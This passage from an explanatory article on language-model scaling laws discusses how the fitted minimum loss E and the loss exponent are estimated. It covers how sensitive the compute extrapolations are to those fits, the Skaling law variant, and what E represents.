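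*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, had only six data points per system, covering about a tenfold range of compute. Changing the minimum loss, E, by up to 10 percent up or down raised the fitting error by at most 27 percent. Lowering E lowered every exponent, but the difference between the two systems' exponents hardly changed. Comparisons between exponents can therefore be more reliable than the exponents themselves if the fits use the same E.

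*A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues more generally that the irreducible term and the shape of the curve are one degree of freedom, so a fitted minimum does not measure the true one.

Knowing γ in advance would make E much easier to determine. *Neural Scaling Universality* hypothesizes that changes in architecture or data alter the coefficients of scaling laws but not their exponents, and says this still needs to be verified. If γ is exactly one sixth, matching the corrected curve over DeepMind's fixed budgets gives an E of about 1.77.

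### Coming within 0.01 nats of the minimum

Getting within 0.01 nats of E takes log₁₀(r/0.01)/γ orders of magnitude more compute, where r is the reducible loss at the starting budget. With Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs as the starting point, the two fits give these results.

| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss at the start | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| Loss exponent, γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |
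| Further orders of magnitude | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| Total compute (FLOPs) | 3 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ |

The corrected fit uses 240 of the 400-odd runs behind the original, yet the two fits give estimates of the compute needed to approach the minimum loss that differ a hundredfold. About one order of magnitude comes from starting closer to the minimum, and about one from the higher exponent. E and γ tend to rise together, so an error in E affects the compute estimate both directly and through γ.

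The hundredfold range arises because the optimizer behind the original values stopped early, not from ordinary statistical uncertainty. But the corrected fit alone has about as much uncertainty. Its standard error for E is 0.03, so two standard errors either side give a range from 1.757 to 1.877. Across that range, the required increase in compute falls from 7.5 orders of magnitude to 5.5, if γ and the loss at Chinchilla's budget stay fixed. Near the central estimate, each 0.01 nats of error in E changes the compute required by a factor of about 1.4.

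The ranking reverses when both laws are compared at the same target loss. Reaching 1.827 nats, which is 0.01 above the corrected minimum, takes only 1.4 further orders of magnitude of compute under the original law, compared with 6.7 under the corrected law. The original fit therefore requires about 180,000 times less compute to reach this loss, even though it requires a hundred times more to approach its own minimum than the corrected fit does to approach its own.

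### Equally good fits with different forecasts

The usual fitting method doesn't show whether very different parameter values would have fitted almost as well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) presents an algorithm that does. It divides the possible parameter values into boxes and calculates a limit on how well any values inside each box could fit. It then discards boxes that cannot contain a better fit than the best found so far, and splits the others. After a change of variables, every prediction for the training data rises with every parameter, so two opposite corners of a box give the lowest and highest predictions inside it.

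The first test used ten artificial losses at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOPs, with 2 percent noise. Two fits of a power law plus a constant had fitting errors within 0.12 percent of each other and within 1 percent of the lowest possible. At 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, 300 times the largest budget in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

Mlodozeniec and Frei had designed this example to be ambiguous. The true curve is a power law with no minimum above zero, whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. At 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, every fit within 1 percent of the best predicts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239, but the true formula gives 0.045. The change of slope looks like the start of a plateau, so all of these fits badly underestimate further progress. Real losses may behave similarly, since *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling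 Language Models with Momentum* fitted them closely with one fast and one slow power law and almost no minimum.

For real data, they used 123 runs from Chinchilla, 133 from Llama 3, 149 from Apple and 81 from Delphi, an open set of models. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each set from 3,125 starting points, then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute budget in each set, with 20 tokens per parameter, the fits gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. For the Chinchilla runs, 300 times the largest budget is 9 × 10²³ FLOPs, slightly more than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla itself.

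Better optimization would remove some of this disagreement, because the usual method's fitting error was 2 to 180 percent above its minimum. But Mlodozeniec and Frei's search for extreme fits may have missed some, so the true range may be wider. They also took the measured losses as given. Retraining the same models with different random seeds would change the losses slightly, which would change the range of good fits.

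### Runs with too few ratios of tokens to parameters

The choice of runs affects the fit as well. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examined studies that train every model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. If D = rN, where r is that fixed ratio, the Chinchilla law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/r^β)/N^β.

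When α and β are equal, the last two terms merge into (A + B/r^α)/N^α. The runs then determine only the sum in the brackets, so a larger A can offset a smaller B. When the exponents are close but not equal, the runs separate A from B only weakly, and the difficulty grows as the inverse square of the gap between α and β. That gap is 0.054 in the original Chinchilla fit and 0.018 in the corrected one, so under the corrected fit, separating A from B is about nine times harder with runs at a single ratio.

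Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text, using two experimental designs. In the first, they used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. In the second, they paired each of ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data, from about 10 million to 276 million tokens, so the ratio varied much more widely. They fitted four scaling laws to each design and tested them on the same held-out models.

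The more varied design gave better predictions than the fixed-ratio design in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons, with an average error of 0.156 rather than 0.237. The fixed-ratio design had matched the data used for fitting more closely, so closeness of fit was a poor guide to prediction accuracy. The 1,500 comparisons are not independent, since they reuse the same trained models with different random starts for the optimizer. But the varied design also had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations of text, law and number of passes through the data.

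On Wikipedia text, the fixed-ratio runs gave an allocation exponent of 0.36 and the varied runs gave 0.68, a wider gap than the one between Kaplan and Chinchilla. The varied runs also gave E = 0, the lowest value the fitting software allowed, so varying the ratio did not produce a believable estimate of the minimum loss.

It is unclear how far the advantage extends to larger models. In ten public sets of training runs, varied subsets beat fixed-ratio subsets of the same size only about half the time at the study's standard threshold. The Chinchilla runs cover a wide range, from 0.036 to 341 tokens per parameter, and their spread is more than five times what the study's test requires. The uncertainty in the estimate of E from these runs comes mainly from the distance between the measured losses and the minimum, and from the choice of formula.

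### Adding one exponent to the Chinchilla law

The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for parameters and data, which implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta by estimating slopes directly from trained models. Extra data helped larger models more. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

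L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. They compared the two laws on Farseer, a published grid of 404 runs with up to 6.4 billion parameters, and on SK-Grid, their own set of 134 runs with up to 4.9 billion. They held out some runs from each grid and measured the average percentage error in the predicted loss.

| Held-out runs | Farseer, Chinchilla law | Farseer, Skaling law | SK-Grid, Chinchilla law | SK-Grid, Skaling law |
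|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the range of the fit | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Far beyond the fit | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The Skaling law was more accurate in every row. In the last row, though, the difference on Farseer is small, and the results come from only seven runs for Farseer and three for SK-Grid.

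The loss exponent of the new law follows from the Chinchilla derivation. Raising the sum to a positive power does not change which split of compute makes it smallest. With that split, the sum falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the reducible loss falls with exponent

γ = kαβ/(α + β).

Videau and colleagues published the fitted values, from which the orders of magnitude of compute per halving follow as 0.301/γ.

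| Grid and law | α | β | k | E | γ | Orders per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, Chinchilla | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.127 | 2.4 |
| Farseer, Skaling | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.072 | 4.2 |
| SK-Grid, Chinchilla | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.162 | 1.9 |
| SK-Grid, Skaling | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.105 | 2.9 |

On both grids, adding one exponent lowers E substantially and greatly increases the compute needed for each halving of the reducible loss. On Farseer, the law becomes almost a pure power law, with a minimum near zero. Videau and colleagues explain that k and E trade off, because a k below 1 makes the reducible loss fall more slowly at large scale, so a smaller E can fit the same data. They do not conclude that text has no minimum loss. None of their runs come close enough to a plateau to separate the effects of k and E.

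Halving the reducible loss takes more compute under the Skaling law partly because its lower E leaves more reducible loss to halve. Suppose a model on SK-Grid has a loss of 2.75. Under the Chinchilla law, halving the reducible loss brings the total loss to 2.25 and takes 1.9 orders of magnitude more compute. Under the Skaling law, reaching 2.25 takes only 1.5 orders of magnitude more.

The choice of runs also changes E. When Videau and colleagues fitted only the low-compute edges of SK-Grid, the Chinchilla law's E rose from 1.75 to 2.16, and its error on the most distant runs rose to 14.6 percent. The Skaling law's E rose only from 1.14 to 1.18, with an error of 1.2 percent. When they repeated a fit on different random subsets, each law's E varied by just 0.02 to 0.12. Calculating error bars this way assumes that the formula is right, and here the error bars are far smaller than the difference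 in E between the formulas.

The Skaling law and the ordinary Chinchilla law had about the same prediction errors on the rebuilt Chinchilla data. Videau and colleagues got k = 0.77 and E = 1.85 with the Skaling law, and E = 1.91 with the ordinary law. Besiroglu fitted the ordinary law to nearly the same runs and got an E 0.09 lower. Videau and colleagues kept the five unusual runs that Besiroglu left out, and used a version of the Huber function that gives large errors more weight.

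A fit can make good short-range forecasts even if its E is wrong. On Farseer, Videau and colleagues also fitted a power law in compute plus a constant to the lower-compute runs, separately for each ratio of tokens to parameters. For ratios between 10 and 40, these curves predicted the loss of the runs that used the most compute with an average error of 0.77 percent, compared with 0.88 percent for the Skaling law and 3.47 percent for the Chinchilla law.

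### What E stands for

Researchers use E for the entropy of the text, for the lowest loss that a given architecture and training method can reach, and for the constant in a fitted formula. The entropy does not depend on the model. The lowest reachable loss cannot be below the entropy and may be well above it. The fitted constant can be above or below either, because it depends on the training runs and the formula being fitted.

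*Fast and Simplex* (2025) mixes these meanings of E. It describes E as the entropy of natural text, then reports that most new modelling and optimization techniques shift E without changing the exponent. Changing the model cannot change the entropy of the text, so the E that shifts must be either the limit of a method or a fitted constant.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the minimum loss could depend on the architecture. In its model of learning, the loss falls as a network learns many separate tasks. If the architecture cannot express some of those tasks, extra parameters and data may never remove their share of the loss. In this theory, a more expressive architecture lowers the whole loss curve and possibly E, but does not change the exponent.

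There is also a proposal that the bend in the curve comes from the way cross-entropy combines different quantities. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, ranked all possible next tokens by the probability a model gave them and recorded the position of the correct one. They then split the loss exactly into three parts:

loss = error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence.

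Error-entropy is the entropy of the correct token's rank in the model's predictions across the whole text. It is low when the correct token is nearly always near the top. Self-alignment measures the mismatch between how often the correct token has each rank and the probability the model typically gives the token at that rank. Confidence is the logarithm of the sum of those typical probabilities.

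Yan and colleagues measured error-entropy, self-alignment and confidence for 32 models, including some from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families. On the web text collection C4, a power law in model size explained 90 percent of the variation in error-entropy and 87 percent in total loss, but only 22 percent in self-alignment and 5 percent in confidence. Error-entropy made up nearly 90 percent of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. They conclude that only error-entropy follows a power law, and that total loss departs from one because the other two parts do not shrink along with error-entropy.

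The improvement from 87 to 90 percent is modest, and within the Pythia family on C4 the total loss fitted better. Error-entropy must also have a minimum. In the earlier example of "tea" at 70 percent and "coffee" at 30, a perfect model ranks "tea" first, and the correct token is in second place 30 percent of the time. The model's error-entropy is 0.611 nats, which is all of the minimum loss, because self-alignment and confidence are both zero. A pure power law for error-entropy must therefore fail eventually, just as one for total loss does. The decomposition may help explain why current curves bend, but it does not locate the minimum.

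### What an extrapolation holds fixed

A fitted scaling law varies only the number of parameters and the number of tokens. The kind of text, tokenizer, context length, architecture, training method and rules for choosing settings such as the learning rate all stay the same. Under the corrected law, coming within 0.01 nats of E would take about 200 trillion parameters and 2.5 quadrillion tokens of unrepeated text like DeepMind's. The curve could be right even if that much suitable text doesn't exist.

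That budget is five million times Chinchilla's and about a billion times the largest fixed budget in DeepMind's experiment. According to *(Mis)Fitting*, researchers do not agree on how many orders of magnitude they can safely extrapolate a scaling law, and only 13 of the 51 studies it surveyed trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 on the company's main evaluation set, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and its latest models below 0.8. All are far below Chinchilla's E, but they come from different text and tokenizers, so they do not show that any model has gone below a minimum loss. Comparing OpenAI's figures with each other also needs care, because they may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o, a concern thezvi mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

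Training methods are also changing quickly. A METR staff member quoted by thezvi thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the current acceleration in AI research. A new method could shift the curve or change its exponent. It could also lower the fitted E, if that E is only the limit of an older method. Models could then reach losses lower than the old curve allowed with any amount of compute.
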